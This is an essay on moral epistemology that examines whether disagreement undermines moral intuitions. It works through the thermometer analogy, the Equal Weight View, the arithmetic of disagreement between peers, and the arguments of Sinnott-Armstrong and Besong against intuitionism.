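# Moral disagreement as evidence against moral intuitions: the thermometer analogy and its limits

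## Moral intuitions, disagreement and reliability

Moral epistemology is the study of how people can know, or at least reasonably believe, that some things are right and others wrong. Much of it concerns moral intuitions, and a large part of the trouble with these is that people's intuitions conflict. In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people on a track. A bystander on a bridge over the track could push a large man off it; the man would die, but his body would stop the trolley and the five would live. Most people find it obvious that the bystander may not push him, but some find it just as obvious that pushing is permissible, because one death is better than five. If two people who disagree in this way confirm that they have both understood the case, each learns that a sensible person sees it the other way, and it is not obvious how either should respond.

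### Intuitions as appearances

Someone has a moral intuition when a moral claim strikes them as true without their inferring it from anything else they believe. Pushing the man looks wrong somewhat like the way an apple looks green. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* explains that many philosophers who defend intuitions think of them as appearances, or "seemings", which can mislead just as the appearances of sight and memory can.

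The main reason to distinguish intuitions from beliefs is that a person can have one without the other. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. For a similar case in ethics, suppose a surgeon could save five dying patients by secretly killing one healthy visitor and sharing out the organs. Act utilitarians hold that the right act is whichever one produces the most well-being, so they seem bound to approve. Yet Bedke suggests that many of them probably still have the intuition that the killing is wrong, though they no longer believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) adds the example of paradoxes, where each of several claims can still seem true to someone who knows they cannot all be true.

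Not everyone accepts this picture. David Lewis thought intuitions were simply opinions, and Timothy Williamson reports finding in himself no special "seeming" beyond an inclination to believe. McMahan (2013), in *Moral Intuition*, defines an intuition as a moral judgement that does not result from inference, and adds that it need not be instant, since a complicated case may take as much study as a complicated painting. The choice between these definitions matters little for many purposes, but it matters a good deal for the study of disagreement. Two people can share an intuition and still give opposite verdicts because one of them has rejected it after reasoning about the case. Counting verdicts therefore does not show how many people have each intuition.

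### What philosophers use intuitions for

Intuitions serve as starting points, which McMahan illustrates with abortion. Someone who is unsure about abortion, and suspects that a religious upbringing has influenced her views, can start from a belief she is surer of, such as that killing a person is much worse than killing a mouse. She can then ask what makes killing a person worse, and whether a human fetus has that feature.

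Moral intuitions also serve as tests of theories. Act utilitarianism appears to imply that the surgeon should kill the visitor. The killing seems wrong, which counts against the theory unless its defenders can explain the intuition away. W. D. Ross, whose work in the 1930s still shapes this tradition, called the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people "the data of ethics" and compared them to what the senses supply to natural science. On the usual view, an intuition gives a belief some justification, which other considerations can outweigh, and the inquirer adjusts both principles and intuitions until they fit together.

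In 1974 Peter Singer proposed assuming that our particular moral judgements come from discarded religions, warped views of sex and customs that once helped some group to survive, in which case "it would be best to forget all about our particular moral judgments". McMahan replies that physics can overrule common sense because it lets people predict and control events, and no moral theory does anything comparable. Philosophers do not even agree on what would count in a moral theory's favour. This is a fair reply to the proposal that theories should overrule intuitions, but, as McMahan concedes, it does not show that the intuitions are reliable.

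### Three kinds of moral disagreement

Much moral disagreement involves no clash of intuitions, because the parties differ over non-moral facts. Two people who quarrel about boiling lobsters alive may differ only on whether lobsters feel pain. If they settled that, Bedke notes, one would expect the quarrel to end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of the death penalty, on which people often take opposite sides because they hold different beliefs about its effects.

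Other disagreements come from faulty reasoning or bias. Self-interest is an obvious cause, since people tend to resist moral views that condemn what they want to do. A planter who lives off slave labour may sincerely find slavery acceptable, but nobody needs to revise their opinion of slavery on learning this. Prejudice, lack of imagination and failure to think the matter through can have the same effect.

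The remaining disagreements are brute conflicts of intuition, which do not come from ignorance of the facts, faulty reasoning or bias on either side. The footbridge case is a good candidate because the story fixes the facts. The two sides may even agree that saving five people counts in favour of pushing and that one man's death counts against it, but they differ on how much each consideration weighs. Ross thought it self-evident that harming someone counts against an act, but denied that it was self-evident how heavily. *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* gives a less artificial example. Many opponents of abortion think that a fetus has moral status, many defenders of abortion think it does not, and neither side seems to derive its judgement from a deeper moral judgement.

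It is hard to say how many real disagreements are brute, partly because philosophers disagree about what counts as a distortion. Strong emotion might count as a bias, but indignation might sometimes be how a person notices an injustice. David Brink thinks it is a shortcoming never to have tried to fit one's moral views into a coherent system, and by that standard few people outside philosophy departments could have a brute disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral disagreement calls confident estimates premature. That seems right, although the footbridge case at least is difficult to explain away, since philosophers who have spent careers on such cases still disagree about them.

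### Confidence, reliability and peers

We can describe how a disagreement might affect a belief in terms of credence, which is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone with a credence of 0.9 that pushing the man is wrong is fairly sure of it, while someone with a credence of 0.5 is undecided.

Reliability is how often a person, a faculty or an instrument gives the right answer to questions of a given kind. Consistency is how far one judge's answers on several occasions, or several judges' answers to the same question, agree with one another. Bathroom scales that read three kilos heavy every morning are consistent but always wrong. So agreement is weak evidence of reliability until we know more about how it arose. Contradiction is more informative, because two judges who contradict each other cannot both be right.

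A person's epistemic peer on a given question is someone that person considers equally likely to answer it correctly. Some philosophers also require such things as equal evidence and intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of two siblings, one of whom remembers the family piano in the living room and the other in the den. Both lived in the house, both are honest, and their memories of childhood are about equally good.

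A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief, either by being evidence that the belief is false or by giving the believer reason to doubt her own judgment. An old photograph showing the piano in the den would be evidence that the first sibling's belief is false. If she learned instead that she had been mixing up two houses in her memories, she would have no new information about where the piano stood, but she would lose her reason for trusting her recollection. Philosophers use the term "higher-order evidence" for evidence about how well someone has judged. In ethics, a good argument that killing one person to save five is permissible is evidence about the footbridge case itself. If someone discovers that her moral verdicts are harsher when she is tired, she has evidence about how well she judges the case, which may be a reason to be less sure without being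 a reason to adopt the opposite view.

The other sibling's contrary memory is hard to classify, and philosophers dispute what sort of evidence another person's opinion is. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly (2006) maintains that a competent peer's belief in a claim is evidence of how good the peer's evidence is, but not further evidence for the claim. He reasons that counting both the peer's opinion and the evidence behind it would count the same evidence twice. His opponents answer that a reliable person's word is ordinarily a reason to believe something, even if the hearer already has a view. The opponents seem to be right about the piano, at least, because the siblings cannot compare their memories directly and each has little to go on except the other's word.

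### Sidgwick's principle

The present debate goes back to a passage in *Methods of Ethics* (7th ed., 1907) by the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who proposed four tests for a claim that seems self-evident. First, its terms must be clear and precise. Second, it must still seem evident after careful reflection, because people easily mistake familiar opinions for intuitions. Sidgwick observed that people see at a glance what is polite just as clearly as they see what is right, although custom ultimately determines what is polite. Third, the claim must be consistent with whatever else one accepts as self-evident. Fourth, other people must not deny it.

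He defends this last test by arguing that truth is the same for all minds, so if one person's judgement contradicts another's, "there must be error somewhere". If the first person has no more reason to suspect the other mind of error than their own, honestly comparing the two judgements temporarily leaves that person in "a state of neutrality".

Sidgwick's principle requires only that one has no reason to think the other person more likely to be wrong, not proof that the two are equals. He applied it both to intuitions and to conclusions reached by argument. He described neutrality as a state in which the mind goes back and forth between affirming the claim and doubting it, which is what one would expect if an intuition is an appearance that outlasts belief.

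Sidgwick's *Further on the criteria of truth and error* (2000), which appeared in a collection a century after his death, deals specifically with intuitions. He noted that philosophers hardly ever convert one another, and inferred that most of their conflicts come from differences in what seems self-evident to each. The "natural man", he thought, decides at once that the other party is mistaken, but a philosophic mind may not do so unless it can prove independently that the other has an inferior faculty for seeing truths, or truths of that kind. Much of the later debate concerns this demand for independent proof, which rules out dismissing the other person as a poor judge because they have got this very question wrong.

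Sidgwick used his tests against the maxims of ordinary morality, such as that one should keep one's promises. Almost everyone accepts these maxims while they are vague, but that agreement disappears once somebody tries to make them exact. The principles he himself considered self-evident, including that any one person's good is as important as any other's, led him to a form of utilitarianism. But Ross, who also relied on careful reflection, found seven basic duties to be self-evident, and promoting the good of others was only one of them. Given this disagreement, Sidgwick's conclusions seem to do little better on his own test than the maxims did.

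Long before Sidgwick, the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus recommended suspending judgement wherever a dispute could not be decided. Sidgwick made explicit the comparison between two judges, and between one's reasons for suspecting each of them of error, and present-day philosophers have organised the debate around it. On conciliatory views, disagreement with a peer should lower one's confidence, while steadfast views allow one to keep it. Kelly quotes Sidgwick's passage near the start of his paper and argues against it, contending that a person who has examined the evidence thoroughly may go on believing as before. Sarah McGrath took the other side in 2008. She made Sidgwick's condition a requirement for knowledge, and concluded that many people's beliefs about contested matters such as capital punishment and meat-eating do not amount to knowledge.

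### Three questions about disagreement

Moral disagreement can prompt doubts that differ greatly in scope and are easily confused. The broadest is doubt about whether there are any moral truths. J. L. Mackie thought that the variation in moral codes was evidence against them. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) separates several arguments from disagreement against moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels about them. He finds that some clearly fail and that others pose a challenge to realists, but he sees no reason to think realists cannot meet it.

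A different question is whether a person who learns of a disagreement should become less confident in a particular moral belief. One can ask this while assuming that there is a moral truth. In an example of Kelly's, historians disagree about whether Harry Truman decided to drop the atomic bomb partly to intimidate the Soviet Union. Hardly anyone infers that there is no fact about Truman's motives, but a historian may still wonder whether she should be less sure of her own account.

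Moral disagreement may also be evidence that intuition is an unreliable source of moral belief in general, not only on the disputed points. If so, even intuitions that almost nobody disputes, such as that pain is bad, lose some of their support, much as a witness who is wrong on several points becomes less credible on the rest. This inference requires the further premise that the same mental process produces both the disputed and the undisputed intuitions, and a defender of intuitions can reasonably ask for evidence of this.

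When two thermometers in a room give different readings, people doubt the readings and may come to doubt the instruments, but they do not conclude that the room has no temperature.

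## What two conflicting thermometers show

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, describes two people who each check the temperature on their own thermometer. The two thermometers have been equally reliable in the past. One now reads 68 degrees and the other 72, and each owner believes their own reading. Then they compare readings. Kelly takes it as obvious that both should give up their beliefs. The owner of the first thermometer has no reason to favour 68 merely because the reading came from her own instrument, and if the two readings are the only evidence, they are equally strong.

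Christensen (2007) describes an earlier, similar case in *Epistemology of Disagreement*. He imagines that his watch, a one-year-old Acme that has always worked well, reads 4:10, while a friend's watch of the same make and age, with an equally good record, reads 4:20. He now has as much evidence that his watch is slow as that hers is fast, so he should trust both less than he did, and wearing one of them gives him no reason to favor it.

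Kelly and Christensen both use the thermometers to think about disagreement between people. If the owners of two equally good thermometers should give equal weight to both readings, perhaps two equally good judges should give equal weight to both of their opinions. Kelly accepts the claim about thermometers but denies that it settles what people should do once they have examined each other's reasons. Christensen thinks the lesson carries over to people, although he admits that the analogy is crude.

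### The Equal Weight View

According to the Equal Weight View, a peer's opinion should count for as much as one's own. Suppose two jurors have heard the same evidence, and one is confident that the defendant is guilty while the other is equally confident that he is innocent. On this view, both should become undecided. Sidgwick also recommended this when he wrote of a "state of neutrality".

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, supports the view with an argument that does not depend on instruments. Suppose Ann and Ben watch a long series of close horse races and each write down the winners. Ann initially thinks Ben is as good at this as she is. They compare lists but never see the official results. If Ann may be 70 per cent confident that she is right whenever they disagree, then after a hundred disagreements she should expect to have been right in about seventy and Ben in about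 thirty. She should then be extremely confident that she is the better judge. Elga finds it absurd that she could conclude this when all she has learned is that she and Ben often wrote down different horses. He thinks it would be just as absurd if she really had judged the races better, because comparing the lists would still give her no evidence of it.

Kelly accepts this much of the argument and points out that Ben could use the same races to conclude that he is the better judge. Elga compares the procedure to checking one's colour vision by looking at a series of walls, believing each wall is whatever colour it looks, and then counting every belief as a success.

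The Equal Weight View allows Ann to think, in some disagreements, that one of them is more likely to be right than the other. In Elga's full statement, her confidence that she is right should equal the confidence she would have had, before thinking about the question, that she would be right if they disagreed in these circumstances. If she knows that Ben reasons badly in hot weather, and would have expected him to be the mistaken one in 80 per cent of their hot-weather disagreements, she may be 80 per cent confident that the mistake is his when they disagree on a hot day. She may also dismiss an answer that seems absurd to her, such as a share of $280 for a modest dinner when she calculates $28, as long as she would have expected answers of that sort to be wrong. But, as Sidgwick also required, she may not dismiss Ben's answer on the basis of her own reasoning about the disputed question.

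This is a convincing argument against giving one's own opinion extra weight just because it is one's own. It may not defeat every alternative, since Kelly holds only that whoever in fact judged the evidence better may keep more of their confidence. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, reports that one critic has written an "obituary" for the conciliatory view and another has declared "no hope" for it. He still defends it, partly because of the argument about the 70 per cent.

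### The arithmetic of a yes-or-no disagreement

For yes-or-no questions, we can calculate exactly how likely Ann is to be right when she and Ben disagree. Suppose Ann answers correctly with probability p and Ben with probability q, whether the true answer is yes or no. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so Ann is no more likely to be wrong on the questions Ben gets wrong than on the others, and that yes and no were equally likely before either of them answered.

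Both are right with probability pq, and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Only Ann is right with probability p(1 − q), and only Ben is right with probability q(1 − p). If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the probability that it is Ann is

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)].

Suppose Ann is right 90 per cent of the time and Ben 80 per cent. Out of 100 questions, there will be about 18 that only Ann gets right and 8 that only Ben gets right, so Ann will be right in about 69 per cent of their disagreements (18 out of 26). If Ann's reliability, p, equals Ben's, q, then p(1 − q) equals q(1 − p), and Ann will be right in half of their disagreements, however reliable they both are.

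| Ann's reliability | Ben's reliability | How often they disagree | How often Ann is right when they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 48% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 32% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 26% | 69% |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 11% | 92% |

Two experts who are each right 99 per cent of the time hardly ever disagree, but when they do, each has only an even chance of being right. Neither can then reassure herself by recalling how rarely she makes mistakes. Christensen makes the same point about two friends who work out in their heads what each diner owes for a shared meal, and get $43 and $45. Even if the first friend has been right 99 per cent of the time, that record gives him virtually no reason to favour his own answer, because the other friend's record is just as good.

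The formula is closely related to one that Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, trace to an 1857 article by the logician George Boole. If two people independently arrive at credences p and q in a claim, their rule combines these into pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]. They treat a juror who is right with probability q, and who votes against the claim, as having a credence of 1 − q in it. Replacing q with 1 − q gives the formula for a disagreement. Without that change, the rule gives the probability that two people who agree are right. If Ann and Ben are each right 80 per cent of the time and give the same answer, that probability is about 94 per cent.

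With more judges, all equally reliable and independent, only the difference between the numbers on the two sides matters. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of a unanimous vote by ten jurors, which is exactly as good evidence as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000. Many people find this hard to believe, and in practice they may be right to doubt it, since real jurors are rarely independent.

The assumption about prior odds also matters. Suppose that Ann and Ben are equally reliable, but other evidence had already made yes four times as likely as no. Their conflicting answers cancel out, and the odds remain four to one. So a conflict between peers returns them to the odds supported by the rest of the evidence, which need not be even. This other evidence must not include anything they already used to reach their answers, or they would be counting it twice. In a brute conflict of intuition, it is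 often hard to see what other evidence there could be.

### Wrong readings and bad instruments

Readings of 68 and 72 cannot both be exactly right. The conflict may also be evidence that thermometers of this kind are less accurate than their owners thought. The strength of that evidence depends on how large a gap the owners had reason to expect.

Suppose that each thermometer has a standard error of 1 degree, so that its readings are typically off by roughly a degree, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The gap between the two readings then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 degrees, and a gap of 4 degrees or more should turn up only about once in 200 comparisons. If the standard error were 3 degrees, it would turn up about once in three. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that both thermometers are bad, with a standard error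 of 3 degrees, and is otherwise sure that both are good, with a standard error of 1 degree. On seeing a gap of exactly 4 degrees, they should raise the 5 per cent to about 38 per cent. Christensen draws a similar conclusion about the watches. He loses some of his trust in both, as well as inferring that one of the two times must be wrong.

What we can conclude about the temperature depends on which explanation is correct. If both thermometers are sound but slightly imprecise, 70 degrees is the best estimate. If one of them has broken, 70 is a poor estimate, because the true temperature is probably close to 68 or close to 72. If both have a standard error of 3 degrees, there is about a one in three chance that the temperature is below 68 or above 72, so we cannot even assume that it lies between the two readings.

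A single disagreement over a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence about the judges than the 4-degree gap is about the thermometers. Two people who are each right 90 per cent of the time will disagree on 18 questions in 100, if their errors are independent, and two people who are guessing will disagree on 50. One disagreement therefore favours the hypothesis that they are guessing by less than 3 to 1, whereas the 4-degree gap favours the bad thermometers by nearly 12 to 1. The footbridge case taken alone is one yes-or-no question, so anyone arguing from disagreement that moral intuition is generally unreliable needs to know how often people disagree over many questions.

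### What the rate of disagreement can show

Suppose Ann and Ben answer 100 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 30 of them. On each of those 30, exactly one of them is wrong, so together they have made at least 30 errors in 200 answers. Their average error rate is therefore at least 15 per cent. In general, if two judges differ on a share d of the questions, their average error rate is at least d/2.

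This bound is the safest inference from disagreement. It requires only that each question has one right answer, so it holds even if the judges are not equally good and their errors are not independent. But it doesn't show how many errors each judge made. Ann, for example, may have been right every time and Ben only 70 times.

Their disagreement also sets no lower limit on the errors they share. Ann and Ben gave the same answer to the other 70 questions, and if all of those answers were wrong, their average accuracy would be only 15 per cent. Disagreement on 30 questions in 100 is compatible with any average from 15 to 85 per cent. Two judges who never disagree could have any level of accuracy, because comparing their answers cannot reveal a mistake they both make. For example, thermometers from a factory that prints every scale too high can agree perfectly and still be wrong.

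If we also assume that the two judges are equally reliable, with reliability r, and that their errors are independent, they will disagree on a share d = 2r(1 − r) of the questions. Swapping r and 1 − r does not change the product, so two judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time will disagree as often as two who are each right 20 per cent of the time, with d = 0.32 in both cases. If d is 0.3, r is about 0.82 or 0.18. The higher figure is slightly below the 85 per cent cap because independent judges sometimes make the same mistake by chance.

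Adding a third judge does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose three judges are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The first and second will disagree on 26 per cent of the questions, the first and third on 34 per cent, and the second and third on 38 per cent. Judges who are right 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time will produce the same figures, so the judge who looks most reliable might be the least reliable. If we could assume that the judges were better than chance, these rates would be enough to work out how reliable each of them was.

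People don't worry about this with thermometers because they can check them against melting ice and boiling water. Those checks rule out the lower figure, which comparing thermometers with one another could not do.

### Splitting the difference

The owners can settle on 70 degrees if they believe both thermometers are sound. Two people who disagree about whether it is permissible to push the man off the bridge can't do the same, because there is no verdict halfway between permissible and forbidden. A midpoint can be useless even when the answers are numbers. When the two friends get $43 and $45, Christensen thinks they should consider the two answers about equally likely. He does not suggest that each diner owes $44, which neither calculation supports.

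People can average their credences. In Kelly's examples, someone with a credence of 0.8 in a claim and a peer with a credence of 0.2 both move to 0.5, and an atheist with a credence of 0.1 that God exists and an agnostic with a credence of 0.5 both move to 0.3. The Equal Weight View needs credences because, if people could only believe, disbelieve or suspend judgement, the atheist and the agnostic would have no position between them to move to. Someone who ends up with a credence of 0.5 that pushing the man is wrong is undecided about whether it is wrong, and does not think that it is half wrong.

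However, *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (Jehle and Fitelson 2009) shows that simple averaging conflicts with the standard Bayesian rule for learning. Under that rule, someone who learns that a claim X is true should adopt the credences they previously had on the supposition that X is true. In the paper's example, one person has a credence of 0.3 in X and of 0.1 that X and another claim, Y, are both true. A peer has credences of 0.8 and 0.55. If they learn that X is true before they average, their credences in Y become about 0.33 and 0.69, and the average is 0.51. If they average first and then learn that X is true, their shared credence in Y is 0.59. The order should not matter, because they learn the same things either way.

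Averaging also goes wrong when peers agree. Easwaran and colleagues discuss Christensen's case of two doctors who independently work out the right dose of a drug. One has a credence of 0.97 that a certain dose is correct, and the other has a credence of 0.96. If they averaged, the first doctor would become less confident on learning that her colleague had reached the same conclusion. Under the multiplying rule that comes from Boole, both would more sensibly move to about 0.998. The two rules both give 0.5 when the credences are mirror images, such as 0.9 and 0.1, but for credences of 0.9 and 0.3, averaging gives 0.6 and multiplying gives about 0.79. Easwaran and colleagues suspect that philosophers' fondness for mirror-image examples has misled them into thinking that equal weight must mean averaging.

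The Equal Weight View is therefore less definite than the phrase "splitting the difference" suggests, and Elga says that it does not in general amount to averaging. This does little harm to the argument from the thermometers, because when two peers are equally confident of opposite answers, every rule that treats the two people alike and the two answers alike gives a credence of 0.5 in each answer.

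### What the analogy assumes

Conflicting readings show that at least one thermometer is wrong only if both measure the temperature of the same place at the same time, which people normally take for granted. If one hangs by a window and the other above a stove, readings of 68 and 72 may both be correct, and the difference is not evidence against either thermometer. The bound of d/2 fails for the same reason if a question can have different right answers for different judges.

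The owners must also know how reliable the thermometers are. Kelly stipulates that they have been equally reliable in the past, but in real life someone would have had to check them against something else to establish this. Otherwise nobody would know what values to give p and q.

When two equally reliable judges disagree, each has an even chance of being right, whether or not their errors are independent, because the cases where only one of them is right are split evenly between them. The figure of 69 per cent, however, does depend on independence. If Ann is still right 90 per cent of the time and Ben 80 per cent, but Ann goes wrong only where Ben does too, they will disagree on just 10 questions in 100, and Ann will be right on all of them. Independence matters most when judges agree, since a second judge who shares all the errors of the first adds no evidence.

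Finally, the analogy assumes an observer who has no reading of his own. Kelly grants that someone who knows only that one well-informed person has a credence of 0.2 in a claim and another has a credence of 0.8 can reasonably settle on 0.5. Like the owners of the thermometers, this observer has only the two readings to go on. White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether people should also think of their own faculties "the way a third party would". Christensen concedes that the watch analogy may mislead here, because the mechanism of his watch is not part of him. Someone who compares her own moral intuition with a friend's is in a different position from the observer, because one of the two readings is her own judgement.

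## The arguments from disagreement against moral intuitions

Moral intuitionists hold that people can be justified in believing some moral claims without inferring them from anything else. Otherwise, they argue, every moral belief would need support from another belief, without end. Three philosophers have developed arguments from disagreement against this position. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that no informed adult may rely on a moral intuition without some way of confirming it. Brian Besong's argument applies only to intuitionists who think an intuition supports a belief solely because of how it feels. David Killoren sets out an argument that intuition is no better a guide than a coin toss, then tries to answer it.

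### The faulty batch

Suppose someone has a drawer of thermometers and knows that many of them are faulty, but not which ones. If one reads 68 degrees, she should not rely on it until she has tested it, even if it happens to be a good one. Sinnott-Armstrong argues similarly about moral beliefs. Hermann (2017), in *Sinnott-Armstrong’s Empirical Challenge to Moral Intuitionism*, discusses the 2011 version of this argument, whose main example is wine. Imagine that 60 per cent of the wine sold in California was also made there. A customer who buys a glass in California, and knows nothing else about it, should be 60 per cent confident that it is Californian. If she learns that it came from a shop where 99 per cent of the wine is Italian, she should be much less confident. But if it merely tastes Californian to her, that should not change her confidence unless she is an expert taster.

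A moral intuition corresponds to the customer's impression. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument has twelve steps, which come down to these:

1. Informed adults are justified in believing that a large percentage of moral beliefs are untrue.
2. If someone knows that a belief belongs to a class with a large percentage of untrue members, and has no justification for placing it in a better class, then she is justified in thinking that it is quite likely to be untrue.
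3. Nobody can be justified in holding a moral belief while being justified in thinking that it is quite likely to be untrue.
4. Anyone who is justified in placing a moral belief in a better class is committed to an inference that supports the belief.
5. So no informed adult is justified in holding a moral belief without being committed to such an inference.

A person is "committed" to an inference if they are disposed to accept claims that would support the belief, even if they never actually go through the inference.

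Besides disagreement, Sinnott-Armstrong cites the influence of emotion, partiality, lack of sleep, and framing effects as evidence for the first step. Framing effects are changes in people's verdicts caused by the wording or order of the cases, and *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008) rests on studies of them. Hebert (2013), in *Sinnott-Armstrong on intuitionism*, replies that these studies do not show that all moral intuitions are unreliable in all circumstances. Hermann objects that the psychological research shows at most what can interfere with true moral belief, not how often moral beliefs are false. Hermann's criticism seems fair, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, themselves say that earlier experiments could not accurately measure the extent of framing effects.

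Disagreement supports the first step more directly, because contradictory answers cannot both be true. But it also shows where the errors are. When Ann and Ben gave opposite answers to 30 of 100 questions, all the mistakes this revealed were on those 30. The wine customer who knows only the percentage for the whole state cannot sort one glass from another, whereas someone who learns about moral error from disagreement can at least separate the disputed beliefs from the undisputed ones. She therefore has some reason to trust her belief that it is wrong to torture children for fun more than her belief about the footbridge case.

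According to Paár's *Rescuing Ethical Intuitionism from Disagreements* (2014), Sinnott-Armstrong grants that many moral questions may provoke no disagreement, but thinks that the believer must then be able to infer from the lack of disagreement that her belief is trustworthy. He claims only that her intuition is not enough by itself, so he need not claim that she should doubt whether torturing children is wrong.

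### Whether a check turns an intuition into an inference

Intuitionists commonly reply that a check can remove a reason for doubt without becoming the reason for the belief. Paár attributes this reply to Elizabeth Tropman, who points out that someone who believes that promise-breaking is wrong may confirm that her belief is reliable without holding it *because* she has confirmed this. Ballantyne and Thurow (2013), in *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?*, argue similarly that a person who rules out a source of error has inferred only that this source is absent, not the moral belief itself. Paár compares her to a person who sees a cat on a mat, then confirms that her eyesight is good, and still believes that the cat is there because she sees it.

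A thermometer that comes with a certificate from a testing laboratory is a similar case. Its owner learns the temperature from the thermometer, since the certificate doesn't state it. But if she knows that the thermometer came from a faulty batch, she isn't justified in believing the reading without the certificate, and Sinnott-Armstrong needs only this sort of dependence for his argument. The intuitionists seem to be right that a belief can still be intuitive after a check, but they have not shown that an informed adult can do without the check.

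How much this matters depends on why intuitionists wanted beliefs that need no inference. A belief that needs a check can't stop every demand for further reasons. But it may be enough if they only wanted to avoid supporting each moral belief with another moral belief, which Paár notes is often their only aim. Someone can often find out whether other people disagree with her, or whether she was tired when she formed a belief, without assuming anything about right and wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong also limits his conclusion to informed adults, so a child or a medieval peasant might still be justified by intuition alone until they learned how often people go wrong.

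In *How to Apply Generalities* (2008), his reply to William Tolhurst and Russ Shafer-Landau, Sinnott-Armstrong supposes, on Paár's account, that even minimal confirmation could be enough. His view is therefore closer to Shafer-Landau's than it looks. In *Moral Realism* (2003), Shafer-Landau had already conceded that awareness of disagreement can defeat a moral belief if the believer "has nothing to say on behalf of" it when a coherent and well-informed opponent challenges her. He thinks that an intuition initially justifies a belief, and that the believer needs supporting reasons once she learns of such a challenge. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks she needs them as soon as she knows that moral beliefs in general are often mistaken. On a subject such as abortion, where every informed adult knows that others disagree, the two philosophers require nearly the same thing of her.

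It is unclear whether many intuitions would pass a check. Michael Huemer suggested in 2008 that intuitionists should keep the intuitions least open to bias, such as the very abstract one that if one option beats a second, and the second beats a third, the first must also beat the third. Evolution is unlikely to have biased people towards this principle, since our distant ancestors probably did little abstract reasoning. But Paár points out that the philosopher Stuart Rachels rejects even this principle, so it does not escape the problem of disagreement. The belief that it is wrong to torture babies for fun does not entirely escape the problem either, since some capable philosophers deny that anything is right or wrong.

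Hermann thinks the mistake comes earlier, in the comparison with wine. She finds it odd to describe people as using general statistics to estimate how likely their moral beliefs are to be wrong, except in special circumstances, such as when they learn that an experimenter has used hypnosis to influence their judgements. She also denies that every moral belief is open to reasonable doubt. She is surely right about how people ordinarily think, but they do not ordinarily think of their memories in terms of error rates either, and a witness who learns how often eyewitnesses pick out the wrong person has reason to be less sure.

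### Besong's condition for defeat

Besong, in *Moral Intuitionism and Disagreement*, starts from a case slightly different from Kelly's. Mark and Shirley buy nearly identical thermometers and use them to measure the same pail of water at the same time. Mark's reads 50 degrees Fahrenheit and Shirley's reads 70. Unlike the owners in Kelly's case, they know nothing about how reliable their thermometers are. Besong thinks that both should withhold belief about the temperature, because most likely one of the thermometers is broken and neither owner can tell which.

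He contrasts them with Donna and Larry, two equally competent scientists interpreting a complicated set of data. Donna believes the data conflict with all the leading hypotheses, and Larry believes they conflict with all but one. Besong does not find it obvious how these two should respond. Each relies on a long series of judgements and a feel for the subject acquired over many years, both of which are hard to explain to a colleague. It might take a lot of thought to establish whether either has the better case. The Equal Weight View would require both scientists to give up their beliefs, as it requires Mark and Shirley to. Besong looks for a more modest principle that covers the thermometers and leaves the scientists' case open.

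According to his principle, Mark has a defeater for his belief if all of the following are true:

- He is justified in thinking that his belief and Shirley's cannot both be true.
- He knows what his own belief is based on, and she has told him what hers is based on.
- He is justified in thinking that each basis gives some support to the belief that rests on it.
- He has no justification for thinking that one of the beliefs gets stronger support from its basis than the other does.
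- He has no other justified belief that would break the tie.

Besong offers this as a sufficient condition, so he allows that disagreement may defeat beliefs in other circumstances too. Donna and Larry may not meet it, because they may be unable to describe everything their beliefs are based on, and one of them may have justification for thinking her own case is stronger.

### Intuitions that feel the same

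The condition is a problem for what Besong calls the standard account of moral intuitionism, on which an intuition's power to justify a belief depends only on how it feels to the person who has it, such as how vivid it is or how strongly the claim strikes them as true. Huemer holds that if a claim seems true to someone, this gives them some justification for believing it, unless something defeats that justification. Robert Audi holds instead that some moral claims are self-evident, so that adequately understanding them is enough to justify believing them. Besong argues that Audi's view faces the same problem, because Audi also thinks that people can find whatever justifies their beliefs by introspection or reflection.

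Besong imagines two philosophy professors. Dr Gustoff says that after years of thought he finds it self-evident that everyone ought to treat the poor, weak and ugly with as much contempt as possible. Dr Ferguson finds it self-evident that we should treat them with dignity. Gustoff is sincere and intelligent. They compare their intuitions as carefully as they can and find no difference in how the intuitions feel, and neither has any other evidence. If how an intuition feels is all that counts, they are in the same position as Mark and Shirley, and Ferguson should stop believing that the poor deserve to be treated with dignity.

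One might doubt whether two people can compare feelings in this way, since nobody can inspect another person's intuition as Mark can inspect Shirley's thermometer. Besong replies that we normally believe people's reports of how things seem to them, for instance that there seems to be a stone in their shoe. His condition is also met if Ferguson has no justification for thinking that his own intuition has the stronger support, even if the professors cannot prove that their intuitions feel exactly alike.

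Few people have met anyone like Gustoff, but Besong argues that if his intuition can defeat Ferguson's belief, then more ordinary disagreements about euthanasia, the death penalty or eating animals will defeat people's moral beliefs more easily. Every belief that people had inferred from the defeated ones would be undermined too. Besong thinks it implausible that everyday disagreement could destroy so much moral knowledge, so he rejects the standard account rather than conclude that people have no such knowledge.

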